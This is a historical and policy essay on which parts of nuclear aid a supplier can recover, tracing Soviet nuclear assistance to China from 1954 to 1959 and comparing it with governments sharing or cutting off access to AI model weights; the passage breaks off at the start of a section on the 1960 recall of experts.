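# Nuclear know-how that could not be taken back: Soviet aid to China, Atoms for Peace, and shared AI weights

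## What nuclear aid consists of and which parts a supplier can take back

Nuclear aid is help that one state gives another to build and run nuclear installations. It can include uranium, whole reactors, drawings, courses for engineers, and specialists who live on site for years. In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China nuclear aid, some of it meant for weapons, while the United States offered civilian aid to many countries through its Atoms for Peace programme. Some of these relationships later broke down. The supplier could stop giving aid whenever it chose, but how much could it recover from the recipient?

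The question of what a supplier can take back now arises for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. After the US government cut foreigners off from two American models in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, urged states without a leading AI developer to negotiate guarantees of access and to run models on their own infrastructure. Under an earlier plan, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), licensed bodies in each participating state could receive the weights themselves. States that hold encrypted weights under shared keys, which unlock the weights only if enough key-holders take part, need to know how much anyone could undo after decryption before they agree to it.

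### Fissile material and the two routes to it

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split further atoms. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain such a reaction. American law has a near-equivalent term, special nuclear material, which covers plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else the regulator adds (Kerr and Nikitin 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). For a state that wants a bomb, getting this material is the hard part. In an essay for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, calls highly enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor and notes that knowledge of how to build the weapons did not stay secret for long.

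Enrichment is one route to fissile material. Mined uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed. Large power reactors run on fuel enriched to a few per cent. Research reactors use fuel enriched to about 20 per cent, and weapons use uranium enriched to 90 per cent, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear work around the world. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all of these levels.

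The other route uses a running reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. The plutonium stays in the used fuel until chemists separate it out, a process called reprocessing. They have to do this behind heavy shielding because used fuel is intensely radioactive.

Heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, lets a country with uranium ore make plutonium without building an enrichment plant. Most reactors need a material to slow their neutrons. Ordinary water does this but absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel has to be enriched to compensate. Heavy water absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. For this reason, even a few tonnes of heavy water can cause a diplomatic dispute.

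Research reactors are the machines that suppliers most often gave to countries new to nuclear technology. They are small and are not built to generate electricity. The IAEA's *Research reactors* presents them mainly as sources of neutrons for research, education and training, and the IAEA's *What are research reactors* adds the production of radioisotopes for medicine and industry. Most produce no more than 100 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a large power reactor. A country with no nuclear engineers uses a research reactor mainly to train them.

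What people learn there has more than one use. A chemist who purifies isotopes for a hospital learns to handle dangerous material by remote control, as a chemist who separates plutonium must. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make weapons material if its operators enrich the uranium further. Specialists call this overlap dual use, and it means that inspectors can see what a country is able to do more easily than what it intends. The Tehran Research Reactor, which can produce medical isotopes, caused this difficulty in the talks with Iran that broke off when bombing began in early 2026. Grossi said negotiators were assuming that Iran would enrich uranium very little or not at all, while the reactor's fuel needed 20 per cent enrichment. He reported that Iran had made only limited use of the reactor for isotopes, but he would not call it a cover, since his agency assesses capabilities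 and leaves intentions to governments.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows for the overlap between civilian and weapons work. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to show that nuclear material does not go into weapons. They kept the right to civilian nuclear work, which may include enrichment and reprocessing. Robichaud observes that a state can therefore meet all its obligations and still be only just short of a weapon.

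### Five parts of nuclear aid

Nuclear aid can be divided into materials, equipment, documents, skills and continuing services. American law on nuclear exports uses fairly similar categories, though no statute uses exactly these.

Materials are the uranium, plutonium and heavy water that a supplier ships. They are the easiest part of nuclear aid to take back, at least in principle, because staff can weigh them, keep accounts of them and load them on a ship. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, American agreements for civilian nuclear trade with states that have no nuclear weapons must include a right to require the return of materials and equipment if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The right also covers fissile material that the recipient has made with them, which matters because a reactor uses up some of the uranium in its fuel and turns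 some into plutonium.

A supplier's right to demand its exports back does not guarantee their return. The right comes into play when a government has just tested a bomb or thrown out its inspectors, and such a government is unlikely to cooperate. Without consent, the remaining option is force. Grossi was doubtful when an interviewer asked whether special forces could seize the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent. The uranium was in cylinders of highly contaminated gas, much of it under rubble, and he expected decoys among them. He thought a seizure would be very challenging but not impossible. Even removal with Iran's consent would have been awkward. He said negotiators had discussed diluting the uranium because it would be hard to handle if it had to leave the country.

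Equipment, which includes reactors, centrifuges, pumps, instruments and the buildings around them, is harder to take back. A supplier may have a claim to it but needs the recipient's cooperation to remove it. A reactor that has run for some years is radioactive, and most of it is concrete and steel that fits no other site. In practice, taking equipment back means that the recipient agrees to dismantle it or put it out of action. Force can destroy equipment without returning it to anybody. Robichaud mentions Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which Israel had supplied.

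Bombing also leaves much intact. Grossi said the strikes of June 2025 heavily damaged three of Iran's main sites, but that some infrastructure and equipment had most probably survived, and only inspectors on the ground could establish how much. He thought it very possible for Iran to rebuild its centrifuges, since the work consists of shaping and welding metal and making it spin, which ordinary workshops can do. Losing the machines sets a recipient back, but how far depends on whether its people can make new ones.

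Documents include drawings, operating manuals, calculations and research reports. A recipient can return a document and still have a copy or remember what it said. To take back a technical drawing, a supplier would need to recover every copy and prove that nobody had kept another, which no inspector can prove. Even an honest recipient who returns every copy has already read the drawing, and taking the copies by force would not solve these problems. The supplier can still hold back documents it has not yet sent.

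The U.S. Code's clause on returning nuclear aid covers materials and equipment but not technology. For technology, the recipient only promises not to use it for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose. The recipient also promises not to pass on Restricted Data without American consent. Restricted Data is the legal term for information about weapons, the making of special nuclear material or its use for energy, unless that information has been declassified. Congress did reach technology indirectly. If a recipient uses sensitive nuclear technology to build a plant, the plant and the material it produces fall under the same conditions as imported goods. The United States can therefore have a claim on a plant built from American drawings, but not on the drawings themselves or on what people remember of them. Even the promises cover only some exports, because American exporters need no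 cooperation agreement to send nuclear information abroad unless it is Restricted Data, as Kerr and Nikitin point out. Exporters also need no such agreement for dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department controls.

A supplier can stop training a recipient's people, but it cannot take back what they have already learned. There is no object to ship, so even a willing government could not return the skills. Grossi, discussing Iran's centrifuges, told his interviewer that "you cannot unlearn what you've learned". The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme assumed a very primitive type of centrifuge, and Iran has since learned to make some of the most advanced. Grossi did not believe that any war short of a nuclear one could destroy this capability, so stopping aid presumably would not destroy it either.

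Continuing services are what a programme regularly needs from outside: fresh fuel, spare parts, repairs, and resident experts who advise the operators. They are the one part of nuclear aid that a supplier controls completely, because it can stop providing them without taking anything back or getting permission. According to Kerr and Nikitin, Congress added a provision to the American statute in 1978 for halting exports to a country that tests a nuclear device, violates its safeguards or carries on with weapons work. Congress also gave the President ways to waive the halt, including a finding that foreign policy interests require it, so even here the decision is political. The effect of a halt depends on the recipient. A country with fuel in store, another supplier and its own machine shops may hardly be affected, while one with a single foreign-built reactor may have to shut it down.

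### Written knowledge and tacit knowledge

Documents convey only part of know-how, the ability to build and run something. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and by working beside experts. A cookbook gives the oven temperature and baking time, but an apprentice learns when dough has been kneaded enough by feeling it under a baker's guidance.

The difference matters to a supplier because tacit knowledge takes much longer to transfer than written knowledge. A recipient can receive a crate of drawings in a day and copy them the same week, but tacit knowledge takes months or years of shared work. A supplier that withdraws its experts early can therefore interrupt the transfer and leave the recipient with papers that its engineers only partly understand. If it withdraws them late, the recipient already has people who can train others, and the supplier has little hold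 left. Skill, unlike paper, may also fade if nobody practises it, though how quickly has to be established from evidence.

### Ending a flow and recovering a stock

A cut-off ends the flow of aid but leaves the stock, meaning whatever has already arrived, in place. It can stop next year's fuel delivery, but the fuel already in the reactor core stays there. A resident engineer stops advising when he goes home, but his trainees keep what they learned from him. Much confusion about whether a cut-off "worked" comes from mixing up flow and stock, since a cut-off can end the flow completely and recover none of the stock.

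A supplier can also keep monitoring what it does not take back. The U.S. Code requires each recipient to guarantee that safeguards will continue on delivered materials and equipment for as long as it controls them, even if the agreement has lapsed. Monitoring gives a supplier less control than possession, since a recipient can refuse entry and, as Grossi remarked, inspectors cannot work while bombs are falling. But if fissile material is the limiting factor for weapons, a supplier that can still account for the uranium keeps a good deal of control, even after losing control of the know-how.

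Hosted access to an AI model, meaning use of the model on someone else's computers, is an unusually clear example of a flow. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government directed the American developer on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, and the company had to disable both for every customer. By early July the government had lifted the controls, but the Commerce Department kept the power to pull access back, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Because customers had only hosted access, there was no stock of weights for anyone to recover.

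A recipient that has lived through such an episode has good reason to want a stock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on computer chips with built-in controls, proposes that a state could share an AI model onto other states' secured hardware so that nobody could retract it, and that those states could then use it in private. The paper treats the supplier's inability to take the model back as a reassurance to recipients.

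## What the Soviet Union gave China, 1954–1959

China's leaders wanted Soviet help with nuclear weapons years before they got any. In June 1952, after Chinese military planners had considered building an atomic bomb, Premier Zhou Enlai sounded out Soviet officials, according to *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs* (Cui and Wang, 2025). The officials said China was not ready for such technology and should start with conventional arms. They agreed only to help found a military engineering academy. Joseph Stalin, who led the Soviet Union until his death in March 1953, gave China no nuclear aid. His successors gave it a research reactor, enrichment machinery and several hundred experts, and in 1957 they promised it a model of a bomb to study.

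### A reactor in place of a bomb

When Nikita Khrushchev came to Beijing in October 1954, he was still competing with rivals for Stalin's position. Mao Zedong said he was interested in atomic energy and nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), the request surprised Khrushchev. He argued that China needed its money for economic growth and that Soviet weapons already protected the country. Then, to keep Mao's goodwill, he offered a very small research reactor for training technicians and studying atomic physics, but no help with weapons.

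Mao treated the reactor as a first step towards a bomb. On 23 October 1954 he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China had just started research on a bomb. On 15 January 1955 the Communist Party leadership approved a weapons programme code-named 02. Mao told the meeting that China must succeed now that it had Soviet assistance, though it could also succeed alone. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would help China and several Eastern European countries with peaceful atomic energy. The offer included experimental reactors, accelerator designs and fissile material.

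An agreement on uranium followed on 20 January 1955. Shen and Xia's summary of the agreements lists it under 1954, but their narrative gives the 1955 date, as does the historian Austin Jersild's introduction to the Wilson Center's translated Soviet documents, *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. Under the agreement, the two countries would search for ore in China together. China would organise the mining, the Soviet Union would provide technology and equipment, and China would sell its surplus uranium to the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1956 the two governments revised these terms at Soviet request. China took over the management of prospecting and mining, while Soviet experts stayed on and the Soviet Union continued to sell equipment. According to Jersild, the revision also dropped the rule that kept Chinese uranium at home for the country's own needs, and China began exporting it to the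 Soviet Union.

The physics agreement of 27 April 1955 turned Khrushchev's offer into a contract. The Soviet Union would help China design and build a heavy-water reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. It would also send specialists, scientific literature and enough fuel to keep the reactor running, and train Chinese physicists and technicians.

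China had little nuclear knowledge to build on. In January 1955 Zhou told the State Council, the central government's cabinet, that at first he and his colleagues could only recognise terms in the documents. He asked one minister whether he understood atomic energy and, when the minister said no, told him to sit in on courses. That December seven Soviet scientists lectured on the peaceful uses of atomic energy to 1,400 senior officials, including Zhou, and brought films and many books.

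The reactor and the cyclotron were built at Tuoli, south-west of Beijing. Soviet engineers were responsible for the first stage of the design, and the Chinese side supplied survey data and drew up the construction plans. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction on 13 June 1958, and the Soviet side handed it over on 27 September. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*, takes both dates from the official Chinese history. Shen and Xia put the handover ceremony in September 1957, but this must be a slip, because the newspaper report they cite for it appeared on 28 September 1958 and they say elsewhere that construction succeeded in June 1958.

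### Dubna and the Institute of Physics

While the Tuoli reactor was being built, Chinese physicists could work on Soviet machines. On 26 March 1956, China and ten other socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. (Jersild gives 1955, but the founding resolution dates from 1956.) The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth. In the first six months, the Soviet Union put 520 million rubles into equipment and buildings, including what was then the world's largest synchrocyclotron, a more powerful type of cyclotron. Under the institute's regulations, every member state received the research results.

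Chinese scientists could acquire tacit knowledge at Dubna. Wang Ganchang, a leading nuclear physicist, worked there from September 1956 to February 1960, the last year as a vice-director. He recalled that his Soviet colleagues told the Chinese whatever they did not know and tried to get them equipment as early as possible. Another physicist valued the open argument in the laboratory and how quickly it took up results from the rest of the world. Shen and Xia judge that Dubna largely laid the theoretical and personnel foundation of the Chinese weapons programme, although its official work was basic physics.

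Soviet teachers also went to China. Evgeny Vorobyev arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing in May 1957 with about a dozen specialists and stayed until November 1959. He was a close aide of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project. His team trained Chinese specialists to study enriched uranium and plutonium, wrote teaching plans and course materials, and supervised experiments on the reactor. According to Meng Gefei, a former head of the institute, Vorobyev taught the Chinese how to build reactors, organise research and overcome technical problems.

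The institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 people when he left. Shen and Xia describe this as a hundredfold increase in physicists, which is hard to believe for two and a half years. The 6,000 makes sense only as a count of the whole staff, including technicians and workers. A dozen teachers could not have produced that growth, and China supplied the people. A party circular of April 1956 assigned 2,462 university graduates, 760 technical school graduates, 1,895 officials and specialists from other departments, and 5,055 workers to atomic work, and ordered the transferred staff to start at once under Soviet guidance. The Soviet team's contribution was to teach a workforce that the Chinese state had already decided to recruit.

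### From reactors to the 1957 accord

Soviet aid moved from laboratories to industry with an agreement of 17 August 1956 to help China build nuclear plants and laboratories. The Soviet Union still would not help with weapons. When China asked for help with missiles that same month, Moscow offered rudimentary training and university places for 50 Chinese students. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed the missile programme, was very disappointed. In March 1957 Moscow added two sample R-1 missiles, which Soviet engineers had derived from the wartime German V-2, and five specialists to organise teaching.

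By the autumn of 1957 Soviet policy had changed. Nie went to Moscow in September with a delegation of more than 40 people, and Soviet officials produced a draft agreement after less than a week of talks. Mikhail Pervukhin, who headed the Soviet foreign trade commission, told Nie that the Soviet Union had never offered such an agreement before. The two governments signed it on 15 October. Ichikawa, following an earlier work, dates the promise of a bomb model to 15 May, but the Chinese delegation did not go to Moscow until September, and the other histories agree on October.

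In the 1957 accord the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete atomic industry, including research and production for a bomb. It would provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell equipment for enriching uranium, and supply the uranium gas needed to start the enrichment plant. It would also provide sample missiles with their technical papers, help design a test site, and train people to run a test. A supplementary agreement of 29 September 1958 detailed the projects and scheduled them for completion in 1959 or 1960.

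Some of the enrichment machinery did arrive. Evgenii Negin, a Soviet bomb designer who lectured in China, described the deliveries in an article he wrote with Yu. N. Smirnov, which Ichikawa uses as a source. They included gas-diffusion equipment, which enriches uranium by passing it through barriers as a gas, and an electromagnetic separator with 250 tonnes of magnets, which workers had dismantled at Kurchatov's own institute in Moscow. The official Chinese history does not describe these machines, but it has a photograph of a Chinese separation unit. Ichikawa compared the photograph with pictures of the Soviet diffusion type and found the two units alike. This supports Negin's account of the diffusion equipment, but the evidence for the electromagnetic separator is still his account alone.

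Starting with the uranium accord, China and the Soviet Union signed six agreements in under four years. Two dealt with uranium (1955 and 1956), one with nuclear physics (1955), two with industrial construction (1956 and 1958) and one with weapons (1957). Chinese specialists who worked in the programme say the agreements together covered nearly every stage from mining ore to testing a device. The aid falls into the five parts as follows.

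| Part of aid | Main items, 1955–1959 |
|---|---|
| Materials | Fuel and radioisotopes for the Tuoli reactor; a promise of uranium gas for the enrichment plant |
| Equipment | Tuoli reactor and cyclotron; enrichment machinery; mining equipment; sample missiles |
| Documents | Scientific literature; course materials; plant designs; missile manuals; a promise of the bomb model and its blueprints |
| Skills | Research posts at Dubna; university places; Vorobyev's courses; lectures on the bomb; missile training |
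| Continuing services | Resident experts; design work for plants; installation and adjustment of equipment; regular supply of fuel and parts |

The bomb model was an object, but it belongs with the documents because China wanted it for the information it contained. It never arrived because the Soviet leadership cancelled the delivery in June 1959. Resident experts belong under both services and skills because they trained Chinese technicians while installing and adjusting the equipment.

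### How many experts

Published counts of the Soviet experts range from 233 to more than 1,000, largely because they cover different groups. The 233 are those the Soviet Union sent between July 1955 and the end of 1959 for the initial design and construction of nuclear plants. About 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering and design, some at home and some in the Soviet Union. Neither number is a total for the programme. Chinese physicists at Dubna would probably not count as trainees in plant design, and in 1958 alone China received 43 geologists to look for ore and 111 experts from the main Soviet nuclear administration.

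Russian sources put the number of Soviet specialists in the whole nuclear programme at 640. Yuan Chenglong, a former vice-minister of the Chinese ministry that ran the nuclear industry, recalled more than 1,000 in his ministry. Shen and Xia report both totals without choosing between them. The first comes from a later press article and the second from an official's memory some forty years on, and neither comes with a definition of who counted as a specialist. Several hundred is the safest estimate. Cui and Wang give 233 as the number of experts who left China's nuclear industry in July 1960, but the same figure is also used for everyone who came over four and a half years. Those two counts are unlikely to match, so one of the uses is probably a mistake.

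In late 1957 the Soviet Union also sent R-2 missiles, an improved V-2, and assigned 103 specialists to teach the Chinese how to use them. The specialists taught one-to-one for the first three months, and then the Chinese ran the training themselves. By July 1958, 1,357 soldiers could operate the missiles.

### Why Moscow agreed

Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev exchanged nuclear technology for Mao's political support. In 1954 he needed allies in the struggle to succeed Stalin. In June 1957 a group of senior leaders that included Georgii Malenkov and Vyacheslav Molotov threatened his position, and the party's Central Committee expelled them. Khrushchev sent Anastas Mikoyan to China on 5 July to find out where Mao stood, and Mao backed Khrushchev. When Nie had asked for help with bombs and missiles in June, the chief Soviet adviser in China had replied that he had to wait for instructions.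 On 22 July the adviser told Nie that Moscow was willing to help. China had waited more than six months for an answer to its previous requests.

The timing is suggestive, and Shen and Xia "strongly believe" that Khrushchev personally made the decision in order to repay Mao, but they have no document in which he says so. Cui and Wang accept political support as one important reason, but note that the archives opened so far do not show what Soviet leaders were thinking when they approved the 1957 accord.

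Shen and Xia wrote partly against Victor Gobarev, who argued in a 1999 article that Khrushchev was the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution and regarded China as his country's most important ally. In Gobarev's account, Khrushchev armed China out of conviction and stopped once he realised that Mao might turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Conviction may help explain why Khrushchev would consider a step that Stalin had ruled out. It does not explain the timing well, since he presumably believed in revolution as firmly in October 1954, when he refused to help with weapons, as in October 1957, when he agreed.

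Soviet nuclear officials had their own reasons for helping China, which Ichikawa found in letters first published in 2013. On 29 April 1954, a few months after President Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, Kurchatov and Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, warned Premier Malenkov that the United States was developing nuclear research in Western Europe in order to exploit the results. They urged that the Soviet Union do the same for its own allies. They wanted to give China a heavy-water reactor of up to 5,000 kilowatts, a cyclotron and another particle accelerator, with 7 tonnes of heavy water and 3 to 4 tonnes of natural uranium. They estimated the cost at 20 million rubles for the two accelerators, 24 million for the heavy water, 2 million for the uranium and 10 million for other items.

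In a further letter, the two men and Malyshev's deputy, Boris Vannikov, extended the proposal to Poland and Czechoslovakia and cited American support for Belgium, West Germany, Japan and others. They noted that China, Poland and Czechoslovakia had uranium, and that bringing them into the ranks of the atomic powers would be politically significant. Ichikawa concludes that the aims went beyond peaceful research. He also sees a scientific motive. The letter of April 1954 praised individual Chinese physicists, some of whom had studied with leading Europeans such as Wolfgang Pauli and Max Born. Soviet scientists had been cut off from Western colleagues since the start of the Cold War and were eager to talk to these physicists.

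These letters weaken the idea that the reactor was an improvised concession to Mao. Five months before Khrushchev's trip, the Soviet premier, Malenkov, already had a plan for a small heavy-water reactor and a cyclotron, and the agreement of April 1955 closely resembled it. Khrushchev may not have known of the plan when he spoke to Mao, since Malenkov was his rival. Competition with the United States, unlike the need for Mao's support, also explains why Moscow made the same kind of offer to Eastern European countries whose leaders had far less to give Khrushchev. The officials' case therefore seems at least as important as the bargain with Mao in explaining the peaceful aid of 1955. However, the letters contain no proposal to hand over a bomb model, and Shen and Xia's explanation for the promise of October 1957 fits the sequence of events best.

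China also gave the Soviet Union diplomatic support in return. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* says that in December 1957, two months after the accord, the Chinese government publicly endorsed a Soviet proposal to halt nuclear tests for two to three years. In 1960, after the aid had ended, China opposed Khrushchev's disarmament plans. The arrangement was awkward for Moscow from the start, because it had to help China acquire nuclear weapons to get Chinese support for limiting them.

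Cui and Wang suggest a more calculating motive for the aid. They think Soviet leaders expected China to take a very long time to build a bomb and to remain a weak nuclear power even then. In the meantime, aid would make China militarily dependent and let Moscow influence the pace of its work. They infer this from the circumstances, since no document states it, but it would explain why Moscow signed a sweeping agreement and then rationed what it supplied.

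The Soviet leadership was divided over the bomb model. According to Cui and Wang, Mikoyan opposed supplying it and Nikolai Bulganin was in favour. After Khrushchev removed Bulganin from the leadership in March 1958, he leaned towards Mikoyan's view and proposed postponing the delivery. However, Shen and Xia cite a letter of 24 April 1958 in which Khrushchev told Zhou which Soviet agency would handle the model and assured him that it would act quickly. Khrushchev may have been reassuring an ally while he delayed, or he may not yet have made up his mind.

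### What Moscow held back

Until October 1957, Soviet officials limited the subjects their aid covered. Meng recalled that the documents they gave China never discussed developing nuclear weapons. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser, wrote in his memoirs that the Chinese repeatedly told Soviet officials, who declined to respond, that they mainly wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb. Soviet officials therefore knew that China wanted the aid for a bomb, but they still relied on its official label as peaceful.

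After the accord, Soviet leaders could no longer refuse to discuss weapons, so they limited what their experts could say and which products China received. In 1958 Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official of the atomic ministry, told specialists leaving for China that the Chinese wanted to produce a bomb "and we should tell them how to do it". But the written instructions allowed each expert to lecture only on the part of the bomb he had been responsible for in the Soviet design of 1951. Soviet leaders also rejected a proposal to share a more advanced device.

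The Soviets applied the same rule to other equipment. Their army had already retired the R-2 missile when China received it. During the negotiations, Moscow refused to share technical material on nuclear-powered submarines. According to a study by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng that Shen and Xia quote, Moscow also withheld advanced enrichment technology, although it had been generous with the research reactor. Nie concluded that the Soviets wanted China to copy third-line or outdated equipment and stay well behind.

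The rules often left experts unsure what they could say. A 1957 report to the Soviet Central Committee described advisers who had gone to China as teachers without being told what they could disclose. Afraid of punishment, they fell silent or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Meng remembered Vorobyev struggling to answer his colleagues' questions while guarding the secrets of the Soviet nuclear submarine programme.

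By 1959 the Soviet Union had made its instructions to its experts stricter. Early that year, Cui and Wang report, the Soviet government informally advised its weapons experts in China to delay their work. In the autumn Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev left for China to train missile troops, with orders to lecture only on equipment that China already had. When he and Vorobyev disagreed over whether he could say more, he asked his commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who told him not to answer Chinese questions at all.

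### How the limits gave way

Each Soviet lecturer covered only part of the bomb, but Chinese specialists could listen to one after another and put the parts together. Negin and his colleagues from Arzamas-16, the Soviet weapons design centre, were in China from 18 June to 2 August 1958. One of them explained the general physics of the bomb, while Negin and another covered parts of its construction. The Soviet specialists later said that the Chinese got all they wanted within the limits set by Moscow and the lecturers' own knowledge. Negin and Smirnov wrote that the mission had done almost everything, though some mysteries remained for the Chinese.

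These are the memories of men with an interest in showing that they had done their job, and Khrushchev certainly exaggerated when he claimed in 1964 that the Soviet Union had kept no secrets from China. The Chinese official history has the opposite bias, because it credits the bomb to national self-reliance. Cui and Wang, writing in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, take a middle position. They accept that the Soviet technology related to every step towards a bomb, but find that it lacked essential details and equipment, so Chinese scientists had to solve the key problems themselves. Ichikawa, working from Soviet letters and memoirs, thinks the official account understates the help. Both views can be right, because a course that explains every step in outline still leaves a great deal of engineering to do.

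Sending old equipment did little to restrict a recipient that was still learning. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained rocket scientist who led China's missile research, admitted to his soldiers that the R-2 was not advanced, but said it was a teaching tool that would spare them detours. A newer missile would have been a better weapon but might not have been better to learn from first. Chinese officials did not always want teaching tools, however. According to Jersild's documents from the talks of autumn 1957, an officer of the Chinese General Staff told the Soviet side that the best solution would be a finished guided missile able to carry an atomic bomb.

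The distinction between peaceful and military aid failed most completely with the heavy-water reactor at Tuoli, which had both uses. Soviet specialists helped the Chinese obtain a small amount of plutonium from it. In August 1958, two months after the reactor first ran, the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry proposed putting military use first and peaceful use second, and Zhou and the Central Committee approved the policy.

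In December 1959 a report to the KGB, the Soviet security service, described Chinese scientists' attempts to get classified information from a visiting Soviet academician. It also stated that Soviet scientists on secret work often broke the security rules when abroad. The party leadership responded on 16 March 1960 with a resolution requiring specialists abroad to follow the rules strictly and to show nobody secret material beyond what the agreements allowed. By then, more than a year and a half had passed since Negin's lectures, and Vorobyev had already gone home.

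## What the Soviet withdrawal of 1959–60 stopped and what it left

The Soviet retreat from nuclear aid to China began with quarrels that had little to do with nuclear technology. Khrushchev stalled on the promised bomb model from late 1958 and cancelled its delivery in June 1959. Nuclear aid was already declining when the Soviet leadership tightened the rules for its specialists abroad in March 1960. By the end of August 1960, Khrushchev had brought every nuclear expert home.

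### The quarrels of 1958

In November 1957, a month after the accord, Mao told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. The remark shocked Khrushchev and the Eastern European leaders, but Shen and Xia find that Soviet nuclear aid continued smoothly for about another year.

In 1958 the Soviet and Chinese governments quarreled over plans for a joint radio station and a joint submarine fleet. Then that summer China shelled Jinmen, an island off its coast held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Other countries held the Soviet Union partly responsible for an action it had not known about. Khrushchev twice declared in public that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China, and he complained to Mao in person that he had no idea what China would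 do the next day.

A quarrel over a captured missile, though minor beside the war scare, made things worse. During air fighting over Wenzhou, on the Chinese coast, Taiwanese aircraft fired several Sidewinders, new American heat-seeking missiles, and one landed without exploding. Soviet advisers told Moscow, which was giving China weapons technology and asked to examine the missile. Chinese officials did not answer at first, then said they were still studying it. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of technical material on the R-12, a Soviet intermediate-range missile. Several months later China handed over the Sidewinder, badly reassembled and without the sensor from its homing system. The Soviets thought the Chinese had either lost the part or kept it. Shen and Xia take this story from Khrushchev's memoirs, so the evidence for its effect on him is his own recollection.

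Arms control also divided the two governments. Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser, recalled that in 1958 Moscow asked China to support a ban on producing and testing nuclear weapons and got no reply. When Moscow asked in 1959 what China thought about the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese answered curtly that they expected the Soviet Union to carry out the nuclear agreements and supply equipment for making the "final products".

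After the Taiwan crisis, Khrushchev consulted Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear industry, and concluded that China might still receive a sample R-12 but that the Soviet Union had to reconsider supplying the bomb model. If relations did not improve, Khrushchev wanted China to master atomic technology "the later the better".

### The sealed rail cars and the letter of June 1959

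Soviet officials delayed sending the model rather than refusing to. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it and, when the storeroom was ready, objected that it was not secure enough. The Chinese tightened the security until Soviet specialists approved. In October 1958 Moscow confirmed that it would deliver the model, but nothing came. According to an oral history in the Russian magazine *Itogi*, the model and its papers sat for about half a year in two or three sealed rail cars, under guard day and night, because nobody gave the order to send them. Both the Chinese and the Soviet specialists in China asked about the shipment. In 1959 Aleksandr Churin, a deputy to Slavsky, telephoned the party's Central Committee for a decision.

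Khrushchev called a special meeting and decided not to send the model. The Central Committee approved a letter to the Chinese party on 20 June 1959, just before a Chinese delegation was due to leave for talks in Moscow. A Soviet diplomat gave the letter to Premier Zhou Enlai on 26 June.

In its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959), the Soviet Central Committee based its decision to withhold a sample weapon from China on the Geneva talks about banning nuclear tests. It reported that the negotiators had agreed on most of the treaty. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a fixed number of inspections a year in each country, and President Eisenhower, after first refusing, had said he would study the idea. The committee argued that if Western governments learned the Soviet Union was giving China a sample weapon, they might wreck these efforts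 just before a summit meeting. It also argued that if the powers signed a ban and China then tested a weapon, Western governments could leave the treaty and blame the Soviet Union.

The leaders presented the delay as harmless to China. They said Soviet experts there estimated that China would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the design papers before then. Until then, the experts would concentrate on helping China build its nuclear industry, including the plants for fissile material. After the two years, the two countries could decide how to act together. The leaders also said that if war broke out, Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp.

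This was an odd choice for a supplier that wanted to keep China from getting a bomb, because Moscow was promising more help with fissile material, the hard part, while holding back a model and some drawings. The choice makes more sense if the Soviet leaders mainly feared discovery, since a uranium plant might pass as part of a civilian industry but a sample bomb could not. That is an inference from the terms of the letter, but it agrees with the reason the leaders gave.

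It is harder to tell whether the Geneva talks were the real reason. Khrushchev had already told Zhou in the spring of 1958 that he intended to seek arms control agreements with the United States and Britain, as Jersild notes in his introduction for the Wilson Center. Yet later that April he was still assuring Zhou that the model would come quickly, so wanting a test ban had not been enough to stop the delivery. Something must have changed his mind by the autumn. The Taiwan crisis is the best explanation, as Shen and Xia argue, and Roland Timerbaev, a former Soviet diplomat, also thought Khrushchev feared that China would drag him into a war with the West. By June 1959, however, the talks had become serious, and the danger described in the letter was real. Khrushchev probably stalled because of the quarrels and finally refused because of the talks.

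### From a warning to a recall

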